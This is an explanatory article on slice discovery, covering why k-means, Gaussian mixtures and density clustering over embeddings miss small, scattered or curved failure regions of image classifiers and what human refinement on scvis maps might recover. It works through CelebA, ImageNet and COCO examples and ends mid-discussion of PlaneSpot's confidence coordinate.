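# Why standard clustering misses small or oddly shaped failure regions in embedding space, and what human refinement might recover

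## What is a failure region, and how is clustering used to find one?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, and its developers usually judge it by its accuracy, the share of test examples it gets right. A classifier with high accuracy can still do badly on some kinds of input. A common example uses CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, each labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network on 162,770 of these photographs to tell blond hair from dark hair. The network was right on 94.8% of the test photographs overall but on only 41.1% of those showing blond men, which is worse than guessing.

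Blond men hardly affect the average because they make up less than 1% of the training photographs (1,387 images). If the test photographs have the same mix, a network could get every blond man wrong and lose less than one point of overall accuracy. Their rarity is probably also part of why networks get them wrong. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) reports that men make up 6% of the blond faces, so a network that uses signs of gender to predict hair colour loses little accuracy in training. The networks in that paper showed almost the same split, with 95.7% accuracy overall and 40.3% on the worst group.

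Blond men are a failure region of these networks, meaning a set of inputs that share a describable property and on which a model errs much more often than elsewhere. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) call such regions underperforming "slices" in *Domino*, while Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) use "blindspot" in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Models*. The threshold for "much more often" is a matter of choice. Eyuboglu and colleagues required a gap of ten percentage points in accuracy when they built their test cases, and other researchers have used twenty.

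The describable property matters as much as the errors. Anyone can assemble a set with 0% accuracy by collecting the model's mistakes, but if those mistakes share no describable property, developers can do little about them. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a company whose self-driving car fails to detect stop signs in snow. With that description, the company can gather more photographs from snowy places or delay the launch there.

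Coherence is the degree to which the members of a group share one describable property. Two groups can have the same error rate but very different coherence. In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) ran two search methods on the blond faces in CelebA, where their network's accuracy was 76.4%. One method returned a group with 34.6% accuracy and the other a group with 33.8%. Every face sampled from the 33.8% group was a man's, compared with somewhat more than half of those from the 34.6% group, where a viewer would have had trouble saying what the pictures had in common.

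A group can also be coherent and full of errors without being a failure region. Suppose a model is right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people. Plumb and colleagues point out that a search method that returns only the other 10% will give the impression that the model always fails on such pictures. The term "returned group" is therefore useful for whatever an algorithm or a person proposes, whether or not it turns out to be a failure region.

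### Why the search has to do without labels

You can find the blond men in CelebA with one line of code because the dataset has a column for gender. Most datasets have no column for the attribute that defines the failing group. For example, networks that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays can come to rely on the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. Such networks miss collapsed lungs in patients without a drain, who are still waiting for treatment. Many X-ray datasets do not record who has a drain, according to Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings*, so a hospital cannot simply compute the accuracy for patients without one. It could pay annotators to add the column, but only if someone had already thought to check for drains.

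Slice discovery is the task of finding failure regions without labels for properties such as gender. The search is unsupervised only in this sense, since the algorithm still has the inputs, the correct classes and the model's predictions. CelebA is popular in this research because it includes gender labels, which researchers can withhold from the algorithm and then use to check its results.

The algorithm works from an embedding instead of labels. An embedding is the list of numbers by which a neural network represents an input. Similar inputs tend to have similar lists, so the algorithm can treat each input as a point in space and look for groups of neighbouring points. Sohoni and colleagues argue that failure regions should be detectable in this space. The last step of a classifier computes its answer only from the embedding in its last hidden layer. If blond men and blond women had the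 same distribution in that embedding, the network would have to be equally accurate on both. It isn't, so the distributions must differ, and the larger the gap in accuracy, the more they must differ.

This is a good argument, but it shows only that two distributions differ. They can differ without forming the two separate clumps that clustering needs. The argument also applies only to the model's own embedding, and many methods use a different one.

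### The pipeline

The usual procedure starts by running the trained model on labelled data that it did not see in training. Networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, so testing on it would reveal very little. Sagawa and colleagues' network, for example, was at least 99.9% accurate on every group in its training set, including blond men. Many methods then take one class at a time, such as only the faces that really are blond, so that all the errors are of one type.

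The next choice is the embedding, which can be the model's own last hidden layer or the output of an outside model such as CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text from the web. This choice can determine whether the search succeeds, because no clustering algorithm can find blond men as a group if the embedding scatters them evenly among blond women. With the classifier's own embedding, the best-matching group that Sohoni and colleagues obtained held 88% of the blond men in the training set, but blond men made up only 14% of the group. With an outside image model called BiT, blond men made up 93% of the best-matching group, though it held only 68% of the blond men in the training set. On their other datasets, the classifier's own embedding gave better final results than BiT.

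Embeddings are long (the CLIP version that Yu and colleagues used has 512 numbers per image), and clustering is generally easier in fewer dimensions, so many methods compress the embedding first. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the data vary most, which roughly preserves the distances between points. Methods such as t-SNE, UMAP and scvis put more weight on keeping near neighbours close together. A two-dimensional result can be plotted, and "map" below refers to such a plot. Researchers often colour each point on a map by whether the model got it right or by how confident the model was. Biologists developed scvis to identify cell types, and Plumb and colleagues chose it because that task also involves looking for possibly small groups of points in a high-dimensional space.

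Then a clustering algorithm divides the points into groups. Three families matter here. K-means places a chosen number *k* of centres to minimise the total squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. A Gaussian mixture models the data as a sum of bell-shaped, elliptical components and assigns each point to the component most likely to have produced it. Density-based algorithms, mainly DBSCAN and HDBSCAN, join up points in crowded areas and leave out isolated ones as "noise points".

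The algorithm can use positions alone or combine them with the model's errors. PlaneSpot, introduced by Plumb and colleagues, combines them. To each image's two map coordinates, it adds a third, the model's confidence in the correct class multiplied by a small weight. Two faces at the same spot on the map are then farther apart if the model is confident in the correct class for one but not the other. In tuning runs on 20 synthetic problems, this extra coordinate raised the share of planted failure regions that PlaneSpot found from 57% to 95%.

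Domino, the method of Eyuboglu and colleagues, builds the errors into the mixture itself. For an example with embedding $z$, correct class $y$ and predicted class $\hat{y}$, the contribution of component $j$ to the likelihood is

$$p_j \cdot \mathcal{N}(z;\mu_j,\Sigma_j)\cdot P_j(y)^{\gamma}\cdot P_j(\hat{y})^{\gamma}$$

Here $p_j$ is the component's share of the data, and $\mathcal{N}$ is a bell-shaped density with centre $\mu_j$ and shape $\Sigma_j$. The last two factors measure how common the class and the prediction are within the component. With $\gamma = 0$ this is an ordinary Gaussian mixture. As $\gamma$ grows, the grouping depends more on whether examples share the same type of error and less on how close together they lie.

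GEORGE, in the table below, is the method of Sohoni and colleagues.

| Method | Embedding | Compression | Clustering | Use of errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GEORGE | Classifier's own | UMAP, at most 2 dimensions | Extra-fine clustering, with an automatic choice of the number of groups | Optional, through a coordinate related to the loss |
| Domino | CLIP or similar | PCA, 128 dimensions | Gaussian mixture | Correct class and prediction |
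| PlaneSpot | Classifier's own | scvis, 2 dimensions | Gaussian mixture | Confidence |

Clustering usually yields more groups than anyone wants to inspect, so the next step is to rank them. PlaneSpot multiplies a group's error rate by its number of errors. A group of 20 faces with 16 errors scores 0.8 × 16 = 12.8, while a group of 400 faces with 100 errors scores 0.25 × 100 = 25, so the larger group ranks first despite its lower error rate. *CB-SLICE* (2026) ranks by how consistent the errors are and how compact the group is, with a factor of $1 - e^{-N/\tau}$ that shrinks towards zero when the group's size $N$ is very small. Tiny groups warrant some distrust because a handful of errors can be a fluke, but this means a small failure region can get through the clustering intact and still rank at the bottom.

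Finally, a person looks at the top groups and tries to describe what the members of each have in common. This step has changed the most. Domino proposes a phrase for each group by finding text whose embedding is close to the group's average, and the pipeline in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) sends a collage of each group to a vision-language model and asks for five words. That pipeline still begins by embedding, compressing and clustering. Zhang et al. (2025), in *GH-ESD*, describe most existing methods as dividing up either an embedding space or a set of predefined attributes. *CASPER* (2026) reviews clustering methods of this kind for testing systems built on language models.

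None of these steps checks directly for a describable property. Clustering uses closeness in the embedding as a substitute, which can fail. When Yu and colleagues measured the spread of different groups in CelebA, blond men had a variance of 39.6, against 36.2 for blond people as a whole, so the narrower description covered more scattered points.

### Three ways to miss a region

Clustering can miss a failure region by absorbing it into a larger group made up mostly of inputs the model handles well. The group in which 14% of the faces were blond men had about six women for every man, so anyone looking through it would take it for a group of blond women. The correctly handled inputs also lower the group's error rate, which can move it down the ranking. In the same experiments, the lowest accuracy in any returned group was 56.7%, compared with 40.3% for blond men.

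Merging puts two or more failure regions into one group. Plumb and colleagues noticed a second failure region among CelebA's blond faces, made up of women playing sports. If clustering grouped these women with the blond men, the group would have a high error rate and a high rank, so it would probably reach a human viewer. But when trying to name the group, the viewer would find no single description, or one that fits only half the pictures.

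Density-based clustering can also lose a region by treating it as noise. If the region's members are few or scattered, the algorithm may assign them to no cluster, and then nobody inspects them. K-means and Gaussian mixtures normally assign every point to a group, so a scattered region is more likely to be absorbed into another group. Plumb and colleagues use a similar division when they examine why methods fail. They sort the images of a missed region into those the method found and those that were "impure", "merged" or "not returned".

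Sohoni and colleagues reported in 2020 that k-means and Gaussian mixtures often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones. Plumb and colleagues made a broader claim in 2022–23, after inspecting maps of real image models. Several known failure regions were separate from the other data on these maps, they reported, but many were small or unusually shaped, so a standard clustering algorithm was unlikely to find them. They proposed that a person could refine the boundaries instead, and added that nobody had yet systematically compared the benefits of such interactive maps with those of fully automatic clustering.

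## What did researchers see when they looked at the maps?

The claim rests on a case study in an appendix, which Plumb and colleagues called "a minimal proof-of-concept". They worked on one class at a time, such as all the training photographs of tench, a yellow-brown fish. They used scvis to turn the network's embedding of those photographs into a map, and coloured each point by the network's confidence in the correct class, with lighter colours for lower confidence. They then explored the map themselves, looking at the photographs in different parts of it and writing a short caption for each group that seemed to have something in common.

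The classes came from CelebA and two general-purpose image collections, ImageNet and COCO. ImageNet has more than a million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. COCO has pictures of everyday scenes in which annotators marked 80 types of object. For most of the classes, an earlier paper had described a failure region, so the researchers knew what they hoped to see.

These were training photographs, so a pale patch on the map suggests that those pictures are hard for the network, but it doesn't show how accurate the network would be on new ones. The researchers later measured accuracy on new photographs for only one class, the tench.

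### The tench

Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Summit*, had already studied how a network recognises this fish. Their software records which of a network's internal features respond most strongly across the images of a class, then traces which earlier features feed into them. They applied it to InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier that recognises tench accurately, and found that its answer depended partly on a feature for hands holding a fish. Anglers like to pose with their catch, so a network could easily learn to associate hands with tench from photographs.

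Plumb and colleagues could see a region of tench that nobody was holding on their map, but they concluded that this was too broad a description of where the network did worse. The network did about as well on tench lying in a net as on tench in someone's hands. The drop seemed to come from tench photographed underwater, where its average confidence was 84%.

To check, they found 40 photographs of each kind on Google Images and ran the network on them. The intervals below are 95% Wilson intervals calculated from their counts.

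| Tench photographs | Correct | 95% interval for accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Held by a person | 40 of 40 | 91–100% |
| In a net | 39 of 40 | 87–100% |
| Underwater | 35 of 40 | 74–95% |

The netted fish are fairly good evidence against the broad explanation. If the network depended on hands being visible, it should have failed on many of these fish, but it failed on only one.

The evidence that water is the problem is much weaker. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the true accuracies were equal. That probability is about 0.05 for underwater fish (35 of 40 correct) against held fish (40 of 40), and about 0.2 for underwater fish against netted fish (39 of 40). The narrower explanation predicts similar accuracy for held and netted fish, and pooling them (79 of 80) lowers the probability to about 0.015. The difference is probably real, but the result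 depends on only five mistakes on underwater fish.

The gap is also modest, with the underwater tench about 12 points below the held ones. In a separate experiment with COCO, Plumb and colleagues tried to plant failure regions in networks and counted an attempt as a success only if recall (the share of positive images the network caught) was at least 20 points lower inside the region than outside.

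Plumb and colleagues do not name the network they mapped. If it was not InceptionV1, the two explanations could differ partly because they describe different networks. Hohman and colleagues were also describing what the network uses, not where it fails. A network can rely on hands when they are present and still recognise a fish in a net by its scales.

### Four shapes

The tench example shows that a map can help a person find a better description, but the claim about clustering depends on the shapes that failure regions take on the map. Plumb and colleagues' examples fall into four shapes, and each should cause problems for a somewhat different kind of clustering algorithm.

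Some failure regions are small and tight, such as those among COCO's baseball gloves. Krishna Kumar Singh and colleagues had reported in 2020 that recognition of gloves depended heavily on whether people were also in the picture, and ranked this as the most biased of the patterns they listed. On the map, Plumb and colleagues could see the gloves without people, where average confidence was 65%. They also noticed that the network did worse on some groups of gloves *with* people, including a small cluster of black-and-white team photographs. K-means or a Gaussian mixture would probably absorb this group into a larger cluster, because both tend to place their few centres or components where most of the points are. A density-based algorithm has a better chance of finding it, provided its settings allow such a small cluster.

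The gloves also include a region with a blurred edge. The network was less confident about gloves with people who were not on a baseball field. The researchers found that confidence was still low in the photographs surrounding that region on the map, although these did show baseball fields. Any algorithm that puts each point in exactly one group has to cut such a gradient somewhere. A tighter cut makes the group easier to describe but leaves out more of the photographs on which the network does badly.

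Photographs of frisbees without dogs or people are an example of a scattered region. Plumb and colleagues could find them on the map using a description from earlier work, but wrote that the images "look more like outliers than a proper cluster". A density-based algorithm would probably treat them as noise, and k-means would absorb them into larger groups. Drawing an outline by hand would not work much better, since it would also enclose everything between the scattered points, so a person would have to pick the photographs one by one.

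Finally, a region can consist of several separate patches. An earlier paper by Plumb, Marco Tulio Ribeiro and Ameet Talwalkar had reported that a network did badly on ties in photographs without people. Some of these photographs show cats wearing ties, and they sit apart from the others in the network's embedding, so an algorithm that looks for compact groups will probably return them separately. The cats are a real failure region, but a developer who sees only that group may collect more pictures of cats in ties when the network also does badly on ties on shop displays or hangers.

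Plumb and colleagues give another example of how a partial group can mislead. In one of Domino's published results, the planted failure region was people wearing glasses, but the images returned were of men wearing glasses. A reader could wrongly conclude that the network had a gender bias, when the group had only left out half of the region. Plumb and colleagues argue that a person can look at several groups and find the more general description, and that this would be "very challenging to do algorithmically". The claim about algorithms is now the most dated part of their case, because they wrote it in 2022–23, before pipelines like the one in *Beyond Benchmarks* began using vision-language models to describe groups of images.

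Many of these regions involve something missing, such as gloves without people, ties without people, and frisbees without dogs or people, and this is probably not a coincidence. A network may represent pictures similarly because they share an object, but pictures that merely lack a person can show almost anything else, so there is less reason for them to end up together. The same is true of cups without dining tables, a documented region in COCO. Researchers could see this region, but within it they found separate weak spots for cups in bathrooms, cups in living rooms or bedrooms, and cups in sports stadiums.

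One exception is a failure that Sahil Singla and colleagues reported in 2021, using a method called Barlow. They found that an ImageNet classifier did badly on hogs that were not "pinkish animals". That description also defines the group by a trait it lacks, but hogs that aren't pink are usually brown, and the brown hogs were easy to see on the map.

### Misses, mislabelled pictures and a new class

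Plumb and colleagues looked for another of Barlow's failure regions, tiger cats in pictures other than close-ups of the face, but could not find it. This region had the largest rise in errors of those that Singla and colleagues summarised. Plumb and colleagues instead found a group of grey tiger cats indoors, which stood out from grey tiger cats outdoors and from orange ones.

The flattening to two dimensions may have lost the distinction, or the network's own embedding may never have contained it clearly. In either case, more skill at drawing boundaries would not have helped, because there was no visible group to outline. The indoor cats don't make up for the miss, since the researchers did not test the network on new photographs of them.

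Some pale patches came from mislabelled pictures rather than failures of the network. In the tench class, the network's average confidence on one mislabelled group was only 10%, far lower than for the underwater fish. The tiger cat class also included mislabelled pictures. An algorithm that ranks groups by error rate would tend to put such pictures near the top, whereas a person can immediately see that the labels are wrong. This is a good reason to have someone look at the groups, but a weaker reason to have them redraw the groups, because someone who only inspects the algorithm's output would notice the wrong labels too.

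The pictures also don't always show why the network fails. A cup in a sports stadium looks much smaller than one on a dining table. The network may do badly because it has learned to associate cups with tables, or because standard preprocessing shrinks the cup to only a few pixels wide. The same uncertainty applies to a group of photographs of ties with buses, where the tie is often worn by the driver and is tiny. More photographs of stadiums could help if the problem is context, but if the problem is size, the network probably needs higher-resolution images. Plumb and colleagues raise both explanations but don't settle which is right.

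Because a fault is easier to find when you know what to look for, the researchers also tried a class that earlier papers had not discussed. They had a colleague pick one from ImageNet's list, who chose "library" because it seemed related to other classes on the list. On the map they saw two new weak spots. The network was less confident on pictures of libraries from the outside, even if the building had a label saying what it was, and on pictures of a single bookshelf. It was more confident when there were several bookshelves or people near the shelves.

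Only this case resembles real slice discovery, in which nobody knows the answer beforehand. The result is encouraging, but it covers a single class, chosen because it looked likely to cause confusion. The authors acknowledge that the bookshelf finding may also be a problem with the labels, because ImageNet has a separate class for bookcases and a picture of one bookshelf could reasonably go in either class. They did not collect new photographs of libraries to see how often the network was actually wrong.

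### Blond men and the proposal

CelebA offers the closest thing to a comparison between a person and an algorithm. Sohoni and colleagues had found that GEORGE isolated blond men poorly when it used the classifier's own embedding. Plumb and colleagues reported that their map, also made from the network's own embedding, clearly separated blond men from blond women. The map also showed the blond women playing sports, for whom the network's average confidence was 50%. The clustering algorithm may have failed to use information that was in the embedding, but these results don't establish this.

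That conclusion goes too far, because GEORGE's clustering algorithm did not run on a map of these faces. GEORGE automatically chooses between a UMAP reduction and a single number that measures which side of the classifier's decision boundary an example falls on and how far from it. For the CelebA faces, it chose the single number. A group that is clearly separate in two dimensions may overlap with its neighbours in one, so the compression step could explain much of the failure. To tell whether the compression or the clustering algorithm was responsible, someone would have to run a clustering algorithm on the same map that Plumb and colleagues looked at.

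These cases led them to propose an approach usually called human-in-the-loop clustering. PlaneSpot had done well in their tests although it clusters on little more than a map, which suggested to them that two dimensions keep enough of the useful information. A person can also look at a map directly, so they suggested having a practitioner find failure regions by eye, in effect replacing the clustering algorithm. They expected this to work because a person can refine a group's boundary over several rounds and can judge better than the algorithm whether the pictures in it belong together.

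The cases support the second reason more than the first. When the researchers narrowed the tench explanation, recognised wrong labels or connected the cats in ties with other ties, they used their understanding of what the pictures showed. Boundaries matter most for small, tight groups such as the black-and-white team photographs, which a person could quickly circle. For the scattered frisbees and the gloves with the blurred edge, it isn't clear where a person should draw the boundary either.

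Plumb and colleagues also outlined how to test the idea. A user would look at the output of any tool, whether a clustering algorithm or an interactive map, and describe where the model fails. Researchers would then gather new images that match the description, without knowing how the model does on them, and measure its accuracy. They could use this measure to compare very different tools and to identify descriptions that merely fit a handful of chance errors. The researchers ran a small trial of this procedure with the tench photographs, acting as the users themselves.

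All of the evidence comes from image classifiers trained on well-known research datasets, and none from language models or the multimodal systems now in wide use. The people reading the maps had also designed PlaneSpot and knew the literature on these failure regions, so an ordinary practitioner might see less. The most important limitation for the claim about clustering is that the researchers did not run any clustering algorithm, even PlaneSpot, on the maps of the real photographs and score the results. In their synthetic tests, they did find planted regions that PlaneSpot had merged but that were easy to tell apart by eye. For the real photographs, "unlikely to be returned by a standard clustering algorithm" is a prediction, and its plausibility depends on how those algorithms divide up a set of points.

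## Why do k-means and Gaussian mixtures absorb small or curved regions?

K-means looks for the grouping in which the points lie closest, in total, to the centres of their groups. If the groups are $S_1,\dots,S_k$ and $\mu_j$ is the average of the points in $S_j$, the quantity to minimise is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{x\in S_j}\lVert x-\mu_j\rVert^2$$

Finding the true minimum is impractical for large datasets, so most programs use Lloyd's algorithm, which starts from *k* guessed centres. It assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments no longer change. Neither step can increase the total, but the result depends on the starting guesses and may not be the best grouping.

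A small group adds little to this total because it has few points, so an extra centre often lowers the total more by splitting a large, spread-out group than by going to the small one.

### The uniform effect

Xiong, Wu and Chen (2006), in *K-means clustering versus validation measures*, reported that k-means tends to produce groups of fairly similar sizes even when the true groups are very uneven. Researchers now call this the uniform effect. The algebra is simplest for two groups of sizes $N_1$ and $N_2$. As He (2024), in *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means*, explains, minimising the k-means total is then the same as maximising

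$$N_1N_2\,\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2$$

The product $N_1N_2$ is largest when the groups are equal. With 10,050 points, an even split gives a product of about 25 million, while a split into 10,000 and 50 gives only 500,000. To make up for this factor of 50, the centres in the uneven split must be about seven times as far apart.

Suppose 10,000 points form a round, bell-shaped cloud with standard deviation *s* in every direction. A tight failure region of 50 points lies at distance *d* from the middle of the cloud, and *k* is 2. If the failure region gets its own centre, the total falls by

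$$\frac{10{,}000\times 50}{10{,}050}\,d^2\approx 49.75\,d^2$$

compared with a single centre for everything. The alternative is to cut the cloud through the middle. The average of each half lies $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,s$, or about 0.8*s*, from the middle, and the total falls by

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\times 10{,}000\times s^2\approx 6{,}366\,s^2$$

The two savings are equal when *d* is about 11.3*s*, but the failure region has to be slightly farther away to get its own centre, because cutting the cloud also moves one of the centres closer to it. With the best cut, *d* must be more than about 12.2*s*.

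Only about one point in 30,000 in such a cloud lies more than 4*s* from the middle in a given direction, so a tight region at 8*s* would have a wide empty gap around it. Anyone looking at a map would notice the region. K-means with two centres would still get a lower total by cutting the cloud in half than by giving the region its own centre.

The common precaution of running k-means from many starting points and keeping the result with the lowest total would do harm here. If one starting centre landed in the region at 8*s*, Lloyd's algorithm would leave it there and return the right grouping. The program would then discard that grouping, because runs that cut the cloud in half have lower totals.

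More generally, for a cloud of *N* points and a region of *m* points, the simple calculation gives a minimum distance of about $0.8\,s\sqrt{N/m}$. For a region of ten points next to the same cloud, this is about 25*s*. If the cloud is stretched, *s* is the spread along its longest direction, so cutting through the cloud reduces the k-means error even more.

### What happens with real data

In *Advances in K-means Clustering* (2012), Wu ran k-means on 18 datasets with known classes, setting *k* to the true number of classes each time. One dataset had 8,580 newspaper articles about seven sports, with between 122 and 3,412 articles per sport. Wu measured how uneven the group sizes were by their coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the average. It was 1.02 for the true classes but only 0.42 for the k-means clusters.

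The loss was worse in a collection of 1,504 Reuters news articles on 13 topics, the smallest of which had 11 articles. More than 60% of the topics did not form the majority in any returned group.

K-means made sizes more equal in 15 of the 18 datasets, lowering their coefficient of variation. In the other three, where the classes were already nearly equal, the coefficient rose (from 0.04 to 0.57 for a set of handwritten digits). Xiong and colleagues had found that it usually ends up between about 0.3 and 1.0.

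These results don't measure how often k-means loses a clearly separate group. The classes were mostly topics, and their vocabulary may overlap too much for any clustering algorithm to separate them. Wu also used a version of k-means that compares vectors by angle instead of distance.

Adesunkanmi and Kumar (2021), in *Expectation Distance-based Distributional Clustering for Noise-Robustness*, generated three easily visible groups, one of 2,000 points with a group of 500 on either side. K-means with three centres had an accuracy of only 73%. They present this as a problem with unequal sizes, but the way they generated the data suggests that Lloyd's algorithm probably got stuck at a worse grouping than the true one. The true grouping has a k-means total of about 39,000, whereas groupings that cut the large group in two come to about 41,000 or more, so the objective favours the true grouping.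 More restarts should therefore help here, unlike for the region at 8*s*.

Some common scores can hide the loss of small classes. Purity, for example, is the share of points that belong to the majority class of their cluster. *Adapting the Right Measures for K-means Clustering* (Wu, Xiong and Chen, 2009) gives an example with 50 documents in five classes, two of which have two documents each. In one clustering, every cluster has ten documents, and both tiny classes are in a cluster with a different majority class. In another, all five classes are recognisable, but five documents are in the wrong cluster. The first clustering has a purity of 92% and the second 90%, so a researcher who relied on purity would choose the one that lost two classes.

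### Raising the number of centres

Raising *k* can eventually give the small region its own centre, because each further split of the large cloud usually reduces the squared error by less than the one before. If the cloud in the worked example is two-dimensional and the region is at 8*s*, this happens at *k* = 4, with the other three centres dividing up the cloud. A cloud with more dimensions can be split in more directions, so separating the region can require more centres.

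*Clustering of imbalanced high-dimensional media data* (Brodinova, Zaharieva and colleagues, 2017) shows the same trade-off on a two-dimensional dataset with one large group and two smaller ones. With three centres, k-means put part of the large group in with the smaller ones. With six, it isolated both smaller groups but split the large one into four pieces. The paper's method is meant to merge those pieces afterwards.

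Four pieces are easy to deal with, but the work grows quickly when a region is less clearly separate. To get groups of about 50 from 10,000 images, *k* has to be about 200, and someone has to look through all 200 groups. A failure region of 1,000 images would be split into about 20 pieces, and the viewer would have to realise that they belong together.

Small groups also have unreliable error rates. Suppose a model has a 10% error rate everywhere, so there are no failure regions. Each group of 50 images still has about a 2.5% chance of containing ten or more errors. Among 200 such groups, about five would by chance appear to have at least double the true error rate.

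Extra centres don't necessarily go where the errors are largest, either. *Small Is Not Dead* (2026) compares a count-based and a distance-based rule for reviving unused clusters in a method related to k-means. On a dataset of network connections, raising *k* from 256 to 4,096 reduced the average error of the worst 0.1% of points by about 40% under the count rule and by 77% under the distance rule. On census data, the choice of rule made almost no difference. Isolated points can therefore still have large errors even with thousands of centres, but how large depends on the data and on how the program places the centres.

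### Straight boundaries

K-means also limits the shape of its groups. It separates each pair of groups with a straight line halfway between their centres, or a flat plane in three dimensions. Each group lies on its own side of all these boundaries, so its outline can't have dents, and the straight line between any two of its points stays inside the group.

When a ring of failing inputs surrounds a core of inputs that the model handles well, the ring and the core have the same mean. The distance $\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert$ is then zero, so separating them gives the same k-means error as using a single centre. Any straight cut through the middle gives a lower error, although it puts half of the ring and half of the core in each group. With more centres, k-means splits the ring into arcs, possibly with slices of the core attached.

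The average of a crescent-shaped region can fall in its hollow, so a cluster that contains the whole crescent also contains any points there.

K-means tends to cut thin strips across, even when they are straight, because their ends are far apart. For points spread evenly along a strip of length *L*, cutting it in half reduces the mean squared distance to the nearest centre by $L^2/16$. In Wu's example, with 500 points in a strip and 500 in a circle, k-means put 106 of the strip's points in the same group as the circle. The true groups were the same size, so their shapes and positions caused the error. K-means returned groups that were less equal in size than the true ones because moving the 106 points increased the distance between the two centres enough to compensate.

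It isn't clear how often real failure regions are curved. None of the cases that Plumb and colleagues describe is clearly a ring or a crescent. But straight boundaries also cause problems for regions with several patches, such as the ties in photographs without people. K-means can put two distant patches in one group only if the group also includes everything on the lines between them.

### Gaussian mixtures

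A Gaussian mixture is more flexible. Qing (2026), in *Individual-heterogeneous sub-Gaussian Mixture Models*, describes k-means as a limiting case of a mixture in which all components are round, have equal shares of the data, and each point belongs entirely to one component. A full mixture drops these restrictions. Its density at a point $x$ is

$$p(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\pi_j\,\mathcal{N}(x;\mu_j,\Sigma_j)$$

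where $\pi_j$ is the component's share of the data, $\mu_j$ is its centre, and $\Sigma_j$ is a covariance matrix that sets the widths and tilt of its ellipse. The aim is to maximise the log-likelihood, which is the sum of $\log p(x)$ over all the points.

In the worked example, splitting the bell-shaped cloud between two components barely raises the log-likelihood, because a single component already fits it. Giving the 50 points at 8*s* their own component raises it by more than 1,000 units. The best two-component mixture therefore isolates the region that the best k-means grouping absorbs.

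Mixtures also fit some shapes better than k-means does. A long, thin ellipse can cover a straight strip, and a narrow component inside a wide one can separate a core from the ring around it. A crescent is still hard to fit because a Gaussian component is densest at its centre, where the crescent may have no points. The mixture needs several short ellipses to cover it, so a viewer again sees fragments.

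The large group in a real embedding is rarely a neat bell shape, though, so it again competes with small regions for components. Suppose an extra component that follows a bend in the large group improves the fit by 0.02 units per point. Over 10,000 points, the gain totals 200 units. A ten-point region would have to gain 20 units per point to match it. If the number of components is fixed, the large group can use up most of them.

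The fitting procedure can also miss a small region. The standard method is expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps, much like Lloyd's algorithm. The first step calculates the probability that each component produced each point. The second re-estimates each component's share, centre and shape, weighting the points by those probabilities. The log-likelihood never falls, but EM can stop at a local optimum, where no small change improves the fit though a very different mixture would fit better.

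If EM starts with ten components at randomly chosen points, the chance that any of them starts within a particular region of ten points out of 10,000 is only about 1%. If none does, the region will probably belong to a component with hundreds or thousands of other points. The ten points hardly affect that component's centre, so EM may never move a component onto them.

Restarts should help Gaussian mixtures more than they help k-means. A run that isolates a clearly separate region will often have a higher log-likelihood, so the program will keep it. But programs can also start EM from a k-means solution, as He mentions, and then the mixture begins with large groups already split and small ones absorbed.

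### The price of another component

More components always allow a fit at least as good, so likelihood alone can't determine how many to use. PlaneSpot uses the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), which charges for every parameter. For a mixture with *p* free parameters and likelihood *L*, fitted to *n* points, it is

$$\mathrm{BIC}=p\ln n-2\ln L$$

and the mixture with the lowest value wins. PlaneSpot clusters in three dimensions, the two map coordinates and the model's confidence. A full component in three dimensions has three numbers for its centre, six for its covariance matrix and one for its share, which makes ten. With 10,000 points, another component must therefore raise the log-likelihood by at least

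$$\frac{10\times\ln 10{,}000}{2}\approx 46$$

The penalty for a component is the same whether it covers 5,000 points or ten. That works out to less than 0.01 units per point for a 5,000-point region, but 4.6 units per point for a ten-point region.

A very tight region can offset this penalty, because the density at the centre of a narrow component is very high and grows without limit as the component shrinks. Suppose there are 10,000 points in three dimensions, and the region sits in an ordinary part of a large, round component. The table gives rough estimates of how many times narrower than that component the region has to be in every direction.

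| Points in the region | Times narrower to improve the likelihood | Times narrower to improve BIC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 14 | 65 |
| 50 | 8 | 11 |
| 500 | 4 | 4 |

The values in the middle column are above 1 because the mixture multiplies each component's density by its share of the data, which lowers the density of a small component. BIC has almost no effect on how narrow a region of 500 points must be, but for a region of ten points it raises the requirement from 14 times narrower to 65 times narrower.

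A scattered region gains little from density, so ten points as spread out as the large component get their own component only if they are far from its centre, about five standard deviations away. The scattered frisbee photographs are therefore unlikely to get one, but a handful of near-duplicate images might, even if the model classifies all of them correctly. Programs often set a minimum width for components to stop them from shrinking onto a few identical points.

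The penalty for adding a component also rises steeply with the number of dimensions. A full-covariance component in 17 dimensions has 171 parameters, so with 10,000 points it must raise the log-likelihood by about 790. In the 128 dimensions that Domino keeps, it would have 8,385 parameters and need a gain of about 38,600, which is hopeless for a small region. Mixtures in many dimensions usually need simpler components or a different way of choosing their number.

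Plumb and colleagues' results fit this pattern. On 50 synthetic problems, they varied how many dimensions scvis compressed the embedding to before PlaneSpot added the confidence coordinate. PlaneSpot found 85% of the planted failure regions with two dimensions and 86% with four, but only 66% with eight and 53% with sixteen. The BIC penalty is a plausible reason for the decline, but they did not test it separately. The compression may also have been worse with more dimensions.

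### Adding the model's errors

The k-means total and the ordinary mixture likelihood depend only on where the points are, not on whether the model got them right. A small region where the model gets every image wrong is therefore no more likely to form its own group than an equally small region where the model is always right. The method uses the errors only afterwards, to rank the groups, and by then the region may already be part of a larger group.

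PlaneSpot's confidence coordinate is meant to fix this. The map runs from 0 to 1 in each direction, and Plumb and colleagues chose a weight *w* of 0.025 for confidence, so two images at the same spot on the map can be at most 0.025 apart.

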